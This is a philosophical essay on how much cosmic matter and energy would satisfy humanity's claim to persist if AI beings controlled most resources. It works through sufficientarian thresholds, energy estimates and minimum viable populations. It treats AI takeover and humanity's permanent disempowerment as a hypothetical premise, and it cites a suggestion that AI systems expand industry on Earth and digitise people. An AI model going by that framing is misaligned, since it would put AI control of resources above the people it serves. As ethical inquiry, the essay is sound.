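# How small a share of cosmic resources would satisfy humanity's claim to persist

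## What it means for humanity to have a claim to persist

Humanity's claim to persist is the moral claim that human beings have, as living individuals or as a continuing group, to go on existing beside AI beings more capable than they are. Philosophers who write about human extinction mostly ask whether it would be bad, and why. A separate question is how much the claim to persist entitles humanity to. For example, AI beings might hold the galaxy but leave Earth to its ten billion humans, who are healthy and at peace. One of these humans could still ask whether humanity is owed more than Earth.

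The case rests on three assumptions. The first is that the AI beings have moral status, which *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) defines as mattering, to some degree, for one's own sake. The second is that these beings control most of the matter and energy within reach. The third is that humanity has some claim to go on existing beside them, and so to some share of the available matter, energy and time for its own use.

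All of this is hypothetical. No AI system controls a planet, let alone a galaxy, and Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, calls it an open empirical question whether an AI system could fare well or badly at all. Hong assumes that one could, because human survival would be much easier to justify if AI systems could not be better off than humans. The case also concerns what humanity is due, which can't be settled by predicting what AI beings would in fact leave it.

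### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. We assume here that such minds have interests that count morally. One example would be a detailed emulation of a person's brain that remembers that person's childhood. Another could be an AI with an architecture very different from a brain's.

Some digital minds might need very few resources to live very well. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, introduced the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. In their hypothetical example, the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life. Speed could widen the gap. Shulman and Bostrom think that fast hardware could fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year, and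 that subjective time is the right measure of what a longer life is worth to the one who lives it. Hong notes that not everyone accepts subjective time as the right measure.

"Super-beneficiaries" is a more neutral name for the "utility monsters" that Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Shulman and Bostrom write that simple utilitarianism implies everyone ought to give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. But they argue that the problem also arises for other moral views. Even if the AI beings violated nobody's rights, they might have stronger claims than humans to public aid or to unowned natural resources, and every such claim would reduce what humans could defensibly ask for.

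Hong reaches a similar result from the other direction. Hong imagines using the resources that sustain one happy human to sustain ten super-beneficiaries instead, each with a hundred times the well-being, and assesses this exchange under the leading theories that rank outcomes by well-being alone. Under nearly all of them the exchange is an improvement, and the rest give no reason to call it a loss.

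The assumption that humanity has some claim to persist is substantial. Someone who rejects it can conclude that humans on Earth are owed nothing. Accepting it requires a reason for the claim, and different reasons support very different shares of cosmic resources.

### What the claim rests on

Hardly anyone disputes that killing or starving the ten billion people alive in the example would wrong each of them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls it the consensus view that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or die early against their will. Torres holds an "equivalence view", on which extinction would be bad only for those reasons. If a superintelligent AI persuaded everybody, with good arguments and no coercion, to have no children, and the species died out over 120 years, an equivalence theorist would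 presumably have no objection.

On this view, humanity's claim to resources is modest and temporary. The AI beings must leave people what they need to live out their lives, and the claim lapses when the last person dies. Those lives could still require a lot of resources. Bostrom and Shulman list extreme longevity among the things that advanced AI could bring, and living ten thousand years takes more resources than living eighty. Many people also want children, so AI beings who forbade them would be harming the living, and the children, once born, would have rights of their own. The claim can therefore last as long as people choose to have families, though nobody ever owes anything to humanity as such. Bostrom and Shulman also think it possible to benefit dead people by carrying out their wishes, and suggest that past generations might get more than 1 percent of whatever humanity receives.

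Many philosophers think that an account in terms of individuals leaves something out. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will survive them. Some think this matters because of the number of flourishing lives still to come. Others think humanity is itself valuable and worth conserving, as other valuable things are.

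Johann Frick defends the second explanation in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), which Finneron-Burns examines closely in *‘Humanity’*. Frick argues that humanity has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake. He points to its capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. The proper response to such value is to cherish and protect the thing that has it, which doesn't require wanting more of it. People who value the Great Sphinx of Giza, to use Finneron-Burns's example, want it to last but don't need a second one.

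If that is right, a small human population might satisfy the claim. Frick's argument gives a reason to keep humanity going but not to make it numerous at any one time, so the AI beings would not wrong humanity merely by leaving its population no room to grow.

One difficulty with the Sphinx comparison is that humans die. Finneron-Burns observes that there is only one humanity, so not wanting "more instances" makes sense only for individual humans. But if respecting the value of humans requires no new humans, then one could respect it fully while the species died out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She suggests that a forest is a better comparison. Preserving a forest doesn't require planting a second one, but it does require replacing the trees that die. It is unclear how many trees make a forest, or how many people make up humanity.

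Torres cites a range of 150 to 40,000 people for the minimum viable population, below which a species lacks the genetic diversity to persist. Even 40,000 is only one person for every 250,000 in the example. That is much too low for Frick, who wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state and thinks that much of what "humanity" means would be lost if each generation started with no knowledge of the one before. Finneron-Burns holds that humanity would already be over if a catastrophe left a handful of survivors who could feed themselves but never rebuild. The share would therefore have to support schools, laboratories and concert halls, and enough people to run them. Neither Frick nor Finneron-Burns says how many people that would take. Ten billion people on a prosperous Earth would surely be enough, and a small fraction of them probably would be too.

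This ground for the claim has no end date. According to Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's future, Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. A reserve is a share that others set aside for humans and guarantee to them while controlling the rest. A reserve consisting of Earth as it is would sustain humanity for a very long time, but not forever.

Ord is concerned with more than survival. He writes that if people learned to travel beyond Earth, they could have trillions of years to explore billions of worlds. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, and Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity* starts from the same definition. By that definition, an existential catastrophe can happen without anybody dying. A comfortable planet that its inhabitants are never allowed to leave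 might count as one, and a person who asks whether Earth is enough may have this in mind.

A claim to fulfil humanity's potential is by far the largest of these claims and the hardest to define. Torres reports an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that about 500 trillion people are still to come, all of them on Earth, if the species lasts another ten million years with a steady population and hundred-year lifetimes. Writers who count digital people living throughout the universe arrive at 10^58 or more, which is about 10^43 times Sagan's figure. Fulfilling humanity's potential could therefore mean a long future on one planet or the use of nearly all cosmic resources.

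It also matters whose potential it is. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord says his use of the word should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. If the AI beings who hold the galaxy came from Earth, then on Bostrom's definition they are humanity, and they might be fulfilling its potential whatever happens to the ten billion. Torres similarly concludes that an AI that replaced *Homo sapiens* entirely would not, in this sense, have caused human extinction. The appeal to humanity's potential, which seemed to support the biggest share, could therefore leave biological people with none.

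Finneron-Burns defines humanity more narrowly, as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She admits that this definition requires an explanation of why the bodies matter. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that whether humans or machines write the music may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to humans, who feel a kinship with their own kind. That feeling may not put AI beings under any obligation. But a claim to exist beside AI beings needs a narrower definition of this sort, because the wider one doesn't separate humans and AI beings into two parties who could divide resources.

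### How much, whether it grows, and on what terms

Even people who agree about the ground can disagree about how much humanity should hold, whether that amount should grow, and on what terms humanity should hold it. Bostrom and Shulman show how far apart the answers can be. They list some minimum levels for humanity in a good outcome, and say that the case for each is plausible but weaker than the case for the one before:

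- everybody gets at least a fantastically good life;
- everybody gets at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe;
- the humanity that already exists controls a significant fraction of those resources, for example 10 percent.

A fantastically good life is a threshold that a person or group reaches by having enough, regardless of how much the AI beings hold. The other levels are fractions of the total. A quadrillionth for each of ten billion people adds up to a hundred-thousandth of the total, and 10 percent is ten thousand times as much. Shulman and Bostrom's earlier suggestion of 0.01 percent for all humans together lies between the two.

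These levels also respond differently to population growth. If each person gets a quadrillionth of cosmic resources, doubling the population doubles the total needed, and a quadrillion people would need everything. If humanity gets a fixed 10 percent, doubling the population halves each person's part. With a threshold, more people also need more in total, but how much more depends on the resources a fantastically good life requires at the time.

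A fair share is what a rule of division assigns to a party relative to the others, whether or not it is enough. Shulman and Bostrom describe a basic income paid equally to humans and to fast-multiplying digital minds. As the digital population grows, the payment falls below what a human can live on and toward the much lower cost of running a digital mind, so the humans starve even though everyone gets the same amount. The ten billion people on Earth could be in the opposite position, with plenty to live on but far less than a fair share. The size of a fair share depends heavily on the rule. If digital minds outnumber humans by a million to one, equal shares per head give humanity about a millionth of the whole, while an equal split between the two groups gives it half.

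A threshold or a fair share specifies how much humanity gets, but not whether others can take it back. AI beings could leave humanity the right amount by either standard and still be able to reclaim it whenever they liked. Some people would say that humanity is owed a standing that others cannot revoke, because living at another's mercy is a form of domination even if the other never interferes. A larger share might give humans more means to defend themselves, but it would not give them a right to keep it. There is also a practical problem. Shulman and Bostrom think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but much harder to find an arrangement that reliably keeps one side from trampling the other later, when machines outnumber and outpace the people the arrangement protects.

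## How big Earth, the solar system and a fixed fraction of space are

Earth and 0.01 percent of the reachable universe would both be small parts of what AI beings might control, but the latter is more than 10^25 times as large, measured by the starlight available in each. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that spacecraft leaving now could still reach despite the expansion of space.

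### Sizes in watts

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. By the time the light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 149.6 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, which is 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sphere's area. Earth therefore intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's output.

Humans use very little energy by comparison. The world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That averages 1.9 × 10^13 watts over the year, or roughly 2,300 watts per person.

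In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates that the Milky Way's stars give off 4 × 10^37 watts, and that all the stars a signal leaving Earth today could reach give off 4 × 10^46 watts.

| What is measured | Power | As a part of the next row | 0.01 percent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in 2025 | 6 × 10^20 J ÷ 3.16 × 10^7 s = 1.9 × 10^13 W | 1.9 × 10^13 ÷ 1.7 × 10^17 = 1.1 × 10^-4 | 1.9 × 10^9 W |
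| Sunlight reaching Earth | 3.8 × 10^26 × 4.5 × 10^-10 = 1.7 × 10^17 W | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 1.7 × 10^13 W, slightly less than humans use now |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 3.8 × 10^26 ÷ 4 × 10^37 = about 10^-11 | 3.8 × 10^22 W, or about 220,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 W | 4 × 10^37 ÷ 4 × 10^46 = 10^-9 | 4 × 10^33 W, or about 10 million Suns |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10^46 W | | 4 × 10^42 W, or two million of 20 billion galaxies |

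The last column uses Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 0.01 percent. The amount this represents depends on the total it is taken from. If AI beings took 99.99 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, people would still have almost as much energy as they use today, but the planet would freeze and nothing would grow.

With 0.01 percent of the Sun's output, humans would have more energy than they could use on Earth, because nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. Spread over Earth's surface, 3.8 × 10^22 watts would heat it to about 6,000 kelvin, slightly hotter than the surface of the Sun. A share that large would be useful only to people willing to live or build elsewhere.

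### Why counts of reachable galaxies differ

Published counts of reachable galaxies differ by a factor of five. Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which argues that AI systems will probably keep humanity alive on a tiny allotment, gives about 4 billion. That figure comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which works out how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Ord gives about 20 billion.

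Part of the difference is distance. Ord's region has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, which is as far as light can get. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that probes launch at 99 percent of the speed of light and then coast. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so these probes get only about 13.3 billion light-years away. Volume increases with the cube of the radius, so Ord's region has almost twice the volume.

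The two counts also include different galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" ones. Ord uses a later estimate of galaxy density, which gives more than twice as many in the same volume. He gets 17.5 billion and rounds it up to 20 billion because the number is so uncertain.

Slower craft would reach far fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg get 762 million at 80 percent of the speed of light and 116 million at 50 percent. On Ord's assumptions, a craft that repeatedly accelerated back to half the speed of light would get half as far as light does and could reach an eighth of the galaxies that light can reach, or 2.5 billion. That is more than twenty times Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for the same launch speed.

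Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies includes galaxies of every size, so how much two million of them would contain depends on which ones they are. All 20 billion together emit only about as much starlight as a billion Milky Ways. A comparison by number of stars is much less certain. Ord puts the total between 10^21 and 10^23, and Armstrong and Sandberg give the Milky Way about 250 billion, so the region could hold as many stars as 4 billion Milky Ways or 400 billion.

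All these counts assume that dark energy, the unknown form of energy that speeds up the universe's expansion, stays constant. Ord thinks this is the best current model but says others are possible. In some of those models, a traveller could reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and 0.01 percent of an unlimited total is not a definite amount. Ord suspects that even then each civilisation would have a finite region, because it would eventually run into others.

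### Flows and stocks

Watts measure a flow. Sunlight that nobody captures today is lost, and capturing it doesn't reduce the Sun's output tomorrow. Matter and the energy stored in it are a stock, which its owners can use only once, but whenever they choose.

Matter holds much more energy than the flow of starlight suggests. Ord says stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light, though he notes that collecting this energy would be a serious engineering problem. At that rate, an asteroid about 90 kilometres across would yield as much energy as all the sunlight that will reach Earth in the next billion years.

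A fixed percentage can therefore mean very different things, depending on what is measured. If humanity is owed 0.01 percent of the solar system's sunlight, it gets about 220,000 times what Earth receives. If it is owed 0.01 percent of the mass, it gets about 33 Earths, but almost all of that mass is in the Sun. If only the planets count, its share is slightly less than the mass of Mercury, which is too small to include Earth, since Earth has about 0.2 percent of the planets' mass.

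The same difficulty arises for the reachable universe. Ord calculates that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 percent of all matter, and it may be impossible to use either. AI beings could hand over 0.01 percent of the matter in the reachable universe without giving humans any stars.

How long a share lasts also depends on what is in it. Earth will remain habitable for perhaps a billion more years, until the slowly brightening Sun evaporates the oceans. A large enough sunshade might postpone this, but in about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant. A right to 0.01 percent of its present output would be worth little after that, unless the holders had saved energy or moved to another star. The Milky Way will last much longer, because its smallest stars can burn for trillions of years and new stars will keep forming for at least a trillion.

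A share of many galaxies would split into isolated groups long before its stars went out. Ord estimates that the expansion of space will cut every group of galaxies off from the others in about 150 billion years. The Milky Way will stay connected to the 54 other galaxies in its group. The Virgo cluster, one of the larger groups, has about 1,000 galaxies, so a share of two million could end up as two thousand groups of that size, with no travel or messages between them. After that, no one could correct an unfair division between groups.

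Digital minds might also get more computation out of the same amount of energy by waiting. The least energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information is proportional to its temperature, and space is cooling. By Ord's figures, the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years as it could today. Other researchers have questioned the value of waiting, and Ord warns that hardware may not work reliably in such cold. Humans with biological bodies would gain nothing by waiting, because they need food and warmth now.

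*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* concludes that, because cosmic resources are finite, a tiny share of them will limit how long individuals and civilisations of a given size can last once the stars have gone out and matter begins to run short. This limit is at least trillions of years away, so it matters to people who want humanity to persist indefinitely but hardly at all to those who want ten thousand good years on Earth.

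### What sparing Earth costs others

To leave Earth alone, AI beings would have to give up less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. They would also give up Earth's 6 × 10^24 kilograms of matter, about three millionths of the mass of the solar system. That share is still tiny, but it is more than 6,000 times the share of sunlight. Earth also contains about half of the material in the four rocky planets, and a builder might prefer that material to the gas of Jupiter or the Sun.

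AI beings would not need that material just to collect sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a swarm of independent solar collectors orbiting the Sun at about Mercury's distance. They calculate that half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun with iron reflectors half a millimetre thick. In their scheme, automated mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, speeds up as each new collector adds power, and takes Mercury apart completely in about 31 years. The swarm would require less than 0.1 percent of the planets' total mass. AI beings would have little reason to take Earth apart unless they wanted to use nearly everything.

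A complete swarm would leave Earth in the dark, so the builders would need to leave a gap that followed Earth around its orbit. The gap would have to be far wider than Earth because the Sun appears as a disc in the sky. In a swarm at Mercury's distance, it would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. A gap that size would take up about 14 millionths of the swarm and let through some 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives. The builders could recover nearly all of the excess with more collectors farther out, or close the gap and light Earth with mirrors.

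The swarm's waste heat would be a bigger problem for Earth than its shade. A swarm that used all the Sun's light would have to give off the same amount of energy as heat, or it would keep getting hotter. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much power from the swarm's heat as it now receives from sunlight. Letting sunlight through a gap as well would roughly double the energy reaching Earth, and Earth would lose its oceans. To keep the planet habitable, the AI beings would also have to point their waste heat away from it or shield it, which would limit how they built and operated things across much of the inner solar system.

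For AI beings who want distant galaxies, the largest loss could come from delay. Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or roughly three galaxies. A year's delay would therefore lose them far more than giving up Earth, which receives only about 4 × 10^-30 of the starlight in the reachable universe. In a comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author says that this is a reason for AI systems to expand their industry immediately, starting on Earth. He suggests that preserving humanity might take the fewest resources if AI systems digitised everybody and ran or rebuilt them when it was more convenient. People who want to go on living on Earth might not agree that this would preserve them.

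The length of the delay is hard to estimate. If sparing Earth meant starting from a small mine on Mercury and waiting the full 31 years, the loss would be around 90 galaxies, or about six billionths of the total. Ord argues that such losses matter only as a proportion of the total, so even a million years' delay would be worthwhile if it noticeably improved the speed of travel, the chance of success or what a civilisation did with the galaxies it reached. AI beings who already hold the Milky Way have industry elsewhere, so leaving Earth alone would hardly delay them.

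## The view that humanity is owed enough, and where enough lies

AI beings could leave Earth to its ten billion people while giving up very little. Philosophers called sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level matters less or not at all. On this view, leaving Earth to humanity might be all that justice requires of AI beings.

### What sufficientarians believe

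The modern debate began with Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). Frankfurt denies that economic equality matters in itself. If everyone had enough, he argues, it would make no moral difference that some people had more. In one example, ten people share forty units of a medicine, and each needs five units to live. If they divided it equally, each would get four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

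Frankfurt uses "enough" to mean more than what a person needs to survive. A person has enough money if she is content, or could reasonably be content, with the amount she has. She may still be lonely or grieving, but her troubles don't come from having too little money.

Paula Casal's "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) divides views like Frankfurt's into two theses. The "positive thesis" is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, and the "negative thesis" is that certain further requirements, such as equality, are irrelevant. Casal accepts a role for thresholds but rejects the negative thesis. Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007) summarises her conclusion as saying that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them. "Priority" refers to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.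 The positive thesis would guarantee the people on Earth a minimum, and only the negative thesis implies that they can't ask for more.

Roger Crisp defends both theses in "Equality, Priority, and Compassion" (2003), starting from a problem for prioritarians. Ten people are in terrible pain, at level 1 on a well-being scale from 1 to 101, and 15,000 people are at level 98. We can raise each of the ten by 50 points or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, worth one point. Suppose that the first point above level 1 has a moral value of 100, the next 99, and so on down to 1 for the last. Relieving the pain is then worth 37,750 and the chocolates 45,000, so prioritarians who use these weights should give out the chocolates. Digital minds could make this problem much worse, because the smallest pleasures of trillions of them could outweigh the agony of every human alive.

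Crisp's solution is a threshold. He imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off and none for people who have enough. Non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority over any benefits to people above it. Among people above the threshold, nobody has priority. Crisp illustrates this with a choice between giving fine wine to ten rich people at level 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people at level 90. He sees no reason to favour the less rich group, even if the groups were the same size and would enjoy the wine equally. Larry Temkin disputes this "Beverly Hills" case in *Egalitarianism defended* (2003), and Crisp replies in *Egalitarianism and compassion* (2003) that Temkin's arguments do not undermine his view.

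Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, offers a weaker version. He keeps the positive thesis that we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, but replaces the negative thesis with a "shift" in our reasons to benefit people further once they have enough. Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, notes that this could mean either that the same reasons suddenly carry less weight or that different reasons take over. On the second reading, a village without clean water can ask for water because it needs it, while a village with plenty can still ask for a lake, but on other grounds, such as fairness. The ten billion people on Earth might likewise have some claim to other stars, though not on grounds of need.

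Nielsen doubts that Shields has shown why sufficientarians need the shift, and finds the version with an upper limit more promising. Huseby also defends an upper limit. In "Sufficiency: Restated and Defended" (2010), he proposes two thresholds, a lower one at which people can meet their basic needs and a higher one at which they are content with their lives as a whole. Humanity could be well past the lower threshold and still short of the higher one.

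### Why humans with enough might have no complaint

Suppose the people on Earth have long lives, interesting work and governments they control, while AI beings in the Andromeda galaxy are a trillion times richer. A human who objects to this has to explain what is wrong with her situation. If the AI beings used their wealth to threaten her or bribe her government, her complaint would be about the threats or bribes rather than the inequality. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, argue that inequalities that seem important are really cases of somebody not having enough. If nobody on Earth lacks anything important, she can object only to having less than the AI beings. Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, holds that most comparative facts like this have no moral significance.

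If astronomers discovered a civilisation in Andromeda whose members had lived blissfully for a million years, people on Earth might feel curious or envious, but it is hard to believe that they had been suffering an injustice all that time. Crisp considers a similar case, in which trillions of beings live far better than anybody on this planet. He finds it hard to know whether this should raise the threshold for having enough, but his intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on Earth is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough.

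Making things more equal might not help anyone. If the AI beings burned all their galaxies, the inequality would disappear, but no human would live any better. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself still seems to have to say that the fire improved things in one respect. Critics of egalitarianism call this problem the levelling-down objection. It would also be odd to take a galaxy from beings who are using it and give it to people who have no use for it.

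The Andromedans, however, took nothing that humans could have had, while the AI beings took nearly everything within reach. A sufficientarian can reply that taking unowned resources wrongs nobody as long as everybody else still has enough. This reply depends on the negative thesis, because it assumes that humans had no claim to any particular part of the universe before the AI beings arrived.

Unlike simple utilitarianism, Crisp's principle would also protect humans by forbidding super-beneficiaries from taking Earth if this pushed humans below the threshold, however much the super-beneficiaries would gain. A person might reasonably give up any claim to the galaxies in return for that guarantee.

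But digital minds would have the same guarantee. If a trillion of them were below the threshold, their needs would have absolute priority over everything humans had above it, and humans could lose their concert halls and spare bedrooms to AIs that somebody else had carelessly created. Absolute priority could also require the AI beings to give up an extraordinary amount. If one person on Earth had an incurable disease, the AI beings might have to devote a galaxy's resources to a slightly better treatment before using anything for themselves.

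In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight argues that giving absolute priority to people having enough is excessive for several reasons, including the size of the benefits that others give up and the number of people who would receive them. He suggests weighing sufficiency against other considerations. The AI beings would then not have to give up the galaxy, but the guarantee to humanity would be weaker, since a large enough benefit to super-beneficiaries might outweigh what humans need.

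### Where the threshold might lie

Survival is the lowest possible threshold. It requires food, water, air and shelter, and a well-run prison provides all of those. If survival were enough, AI beings could keep ten billion people in cells and owe them nothing more.

Basic needs also include things such as health care, sanitation and schooling, and researchers can measure whether people have them. Crisp thinks a threshold set at basic needs is still too low. He describes a society where most people are very wealthy and a poor minority has its basic needs met, and even some needs that aren't basic. He thinks compassion still favours transferring something to the poor, even if they would spend it on things they don't need. Humans living alongside AI beings could resemble that minority.

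Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum prefer to ask about capabilities, what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum's list includes living a life of normal length, forming attachments, playing, and taking part in political decisions. Sen pointed out in "Poor, Relatively Speaking" (1983) that a fixed capability can require more goods as other people get richer. His example comes from Adam Smith, who observed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen shirts, but a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain would be ashamed to appear in public without one.

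If humans had to take part in an economy or a parliament with AI beings, the equivalent of the shirt might be a machine that let them follow a debate conducted a thousand times faster than speech. The threshold would stay the same, but reaching it would take more and more resources. Humans who lived apart from AI beings would not need these extra resources, but they would have no say in decisions about the rest of the universe.

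Shields proposes a threshold of autonomy, the ideal of living by one's own authentic judgments. Huseby divides autonomy into freedom from coercion, having options, and being able to deliberate well. Freedom from coercion can be complete, but there is no upper limit on how many options a person can have. Huseby accepts that additional options eventually become trivial and make no difference to how anybody lives. For most people, another breakfast cereal may already be trivial in this way, but a ban on leaving the solar system wouldn't be trivial for someone who longs to live near another star. So a threshold of autonomy could require access to a few other stars, though probably not ownership of a galaxy.

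Contentment, the threshold Frankfurt and Huseby favour, varies much more from person to person. A monk might be content with a bowl of rice, while an ambitious astronomer might never be content on Earth. AI beings could also fake contentment more easily than any other threshold, by drugging people or raising children to believe that nothing worth seeing lies beyond the Moon. Frankfurt's condition that it be *reasonable* to be content helps with both the drugs and the astronomer's more extravagant demands. But the threshold then depends mostly on what makes contentment reasonable, which we still have to specify.

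Another choice is whether all beings should have the same threshold. Crisp imagines 1,000 people in considerable pain, at level 6, and a contented dog at level 3. If the threshold is 5 for everybody, giving the dog better biscuits takes priority over relieving the people's pain. Crisp is willing to take that conclusion seriously. Humans might be in the dog's position if the threshold were set by the lives that super-beneficiaries can lead. Even the happiest human would be below it, and minor improvements to human lives would take priority over relieving the pain of AI beings above it.

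As an alternative, Crisp discusses Jeff McMahan's idea of fortune, which compares how well an individual is doing with, among other things, the lives its own mental capacities allow. By this standard, a contented dog is not unfortunate, and neither is a contented human whose neighbours are super-beneficiaries. It is less clear whether the human would be unfortunate if the AI beings could expand human minds and chose not to.

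### The energy needed for decent lives

Of these thresholds, basic needs is the easiest to express in watts. In *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy*, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020) listed what a decent life requires, including about 15 square metres of living space per person, a comfortable indoor temperature, 50 litres of clean water a day, a phone, access to hospitals and schools, and several thousand kilometres of travel a year. They calculated that building and running all of this with the most efficient technology available would take 149 exajoules a year for a projected 2050 population of nearly ten billion.

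That is 4.7 × 10^12 watts, or a little less than 500 watts per person. Earth receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so decent lives for everyone would use about one part in 36,000 of it. The 4.7 × 10^12 watts is about a quarter of the world's energy supply in 2025, although the comparison is rough because the supply figure includes energy lost in power stations.

In *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?*, Hickel and Sullivan (2024) similarly estimate that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 percent of the energy and materials the world economy now uses. Both estimates assume that production goes first to what people need. Millward-Hopkins (2022) found that even the amount of inequality people consider fair would raise the energy required by 40 percent, because some people would use much more than the minimum. Decent lives would then need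 about one part in 26,000 of Earth's sunlight.

These figures leave out the sunlight that grows food. An adult who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day takes in about 100 watts. If crops turned 1 percent of sunlight into food, an optimistic figure, each person would need about 10,000 watts of light, and ten billion people would need 0.06 percent of what reaches Earth. That is more than twenty times the energy for everything else on the list. People also need oceans, soil and a stable climate, all of which depend on sunlight that isn't counted as consumption. AI beings who wanted to provide decent lives with few resources would probably find it simplest to leave Earth alone.

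The list describes a modest life, and people with access to advanced AI might reasonably expect a better one. Suppose enough were a million times as much, or nearly half a gigawatt per person. Ten billion people would then use 4.7 × 10^18 watts, roughly 28 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. That much power would overheat the planet if it were all used there, but it is only one part in 80 million of the Sun's output.

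### How many people would be enough

All of the thresholds so far apply to individuals, and none implies how many people there should be. A world in which 40,000 people have enough meets them as fully as one in which ten billion do. The population could fall that far without wronging any individual if people chose to have fewer children. If humanity as a group has a claim to persist, there must be some number below which it no longer has enough people.

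Researchers who design starships for voyages lasting many generations have tried to calculate the minimum. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year journey to Proxima Centauri b, a planet orbiting the nearest star to the Sun. Their program follows each crew member from birth to death, with random variation in fertility, lifespan and accidents. It prevents close relatives from having children together and limits births as the ship fills up. A starting crew of 98 was enough for the simulated voyages to succeed reliably.

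The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) got a far higher number for a voyage of only about 150 years. Using population genetics and computer models, he estimated that a population would need 14,000 to 44,000 people to stay healthy despite inbreeding, the founders' limited genetic diversity, and at least one severe catastrophe. He recommended 40,000, including 23,400 of reproductive age. This is about 400 times Marin and Beluffi's estimate, mainly because Smith allows for disaster and a gradual loss of genetic health, while they rely on careful control of who has children with whom.

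Jean-Marc Salotti (2020) estimated, based on labour instead of genetics, that 110 people could survive on Mars. He compared the hours of work settlers would need to do to stay alive with the hours they would have. Each person has less to do in a larger group because people can share tasks and tools.

Forty thousand people living decently would use about 20 megawatts, which a few large wind turbines could supply. But a population this small would probably fall short of the flourishing that Frick and Finneron-Burns ask for. It might have one orchestra, and it could hardly staff a modern chip industry as well as its hospitals, farms and schools. It also might not last, since even the longer simulation covers only 6,300 years.

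A very small group might also have to sacrifice its members' autonomy. Marin and Beluffi's crew lasts because it follows rules about when to have children and with whom. If the people on the ship would rather marry their second cousins or have no children, the group's survival depends on overriding them. A population of millions can let people make these choices themselves, which is a reason to think that "enough" means many more people than the viable minimum. John Rawls similarly argued that each generation need save wealth only until its successors can maintain just institutions, though nobody knows what population that would take.

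### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Critics often object that sufficientarians can only set the threshold arbitrarily. Richard Arneson sees no single level, or even a broad band, at which a person suddenly has enough. If 500 watts is enough, it seems strange that 499 is an injustice. *What is the point of sufficiency?* (2016) goes further, arguing that sufficientarians who evaluate outcomes must base their threshold on some value beyond what is good for particular people, and that no value seems suitable.

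Some thresholds are less arbitrary than others. Huseby points out that a good which a person can have completely, such as freedom from coercion, has a natural threshold, because there is nothing further to give. Most goods aren't like this, and Huseby criticises Shields for leaving the level of sufficient autonomy unclear. Timmer (2021) defends thresholds differently, arguing that they don't have to reflect some fact about human nature. Sufficientarians need a reason to give more priority to benefits within a certain range, and they can recognise several ranges at once. A starving person, a person without a school and a person without a telescope could each fall below a different threshold, with different degrees of urgency.

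When AI beings control a galaxy, the exact threshold for enough may hardly matter. Whether it is 500 watts per person or half a gigawatt, humanity would need only a tiny part of the Sun's output. An AI government unsure of the threshold could choose the highest plausible level and give up almost nothing. This works for any finite threshold, but not if enough includes living forever or letting the population grow without limit, because then no finite amount is certain to be sufficient.

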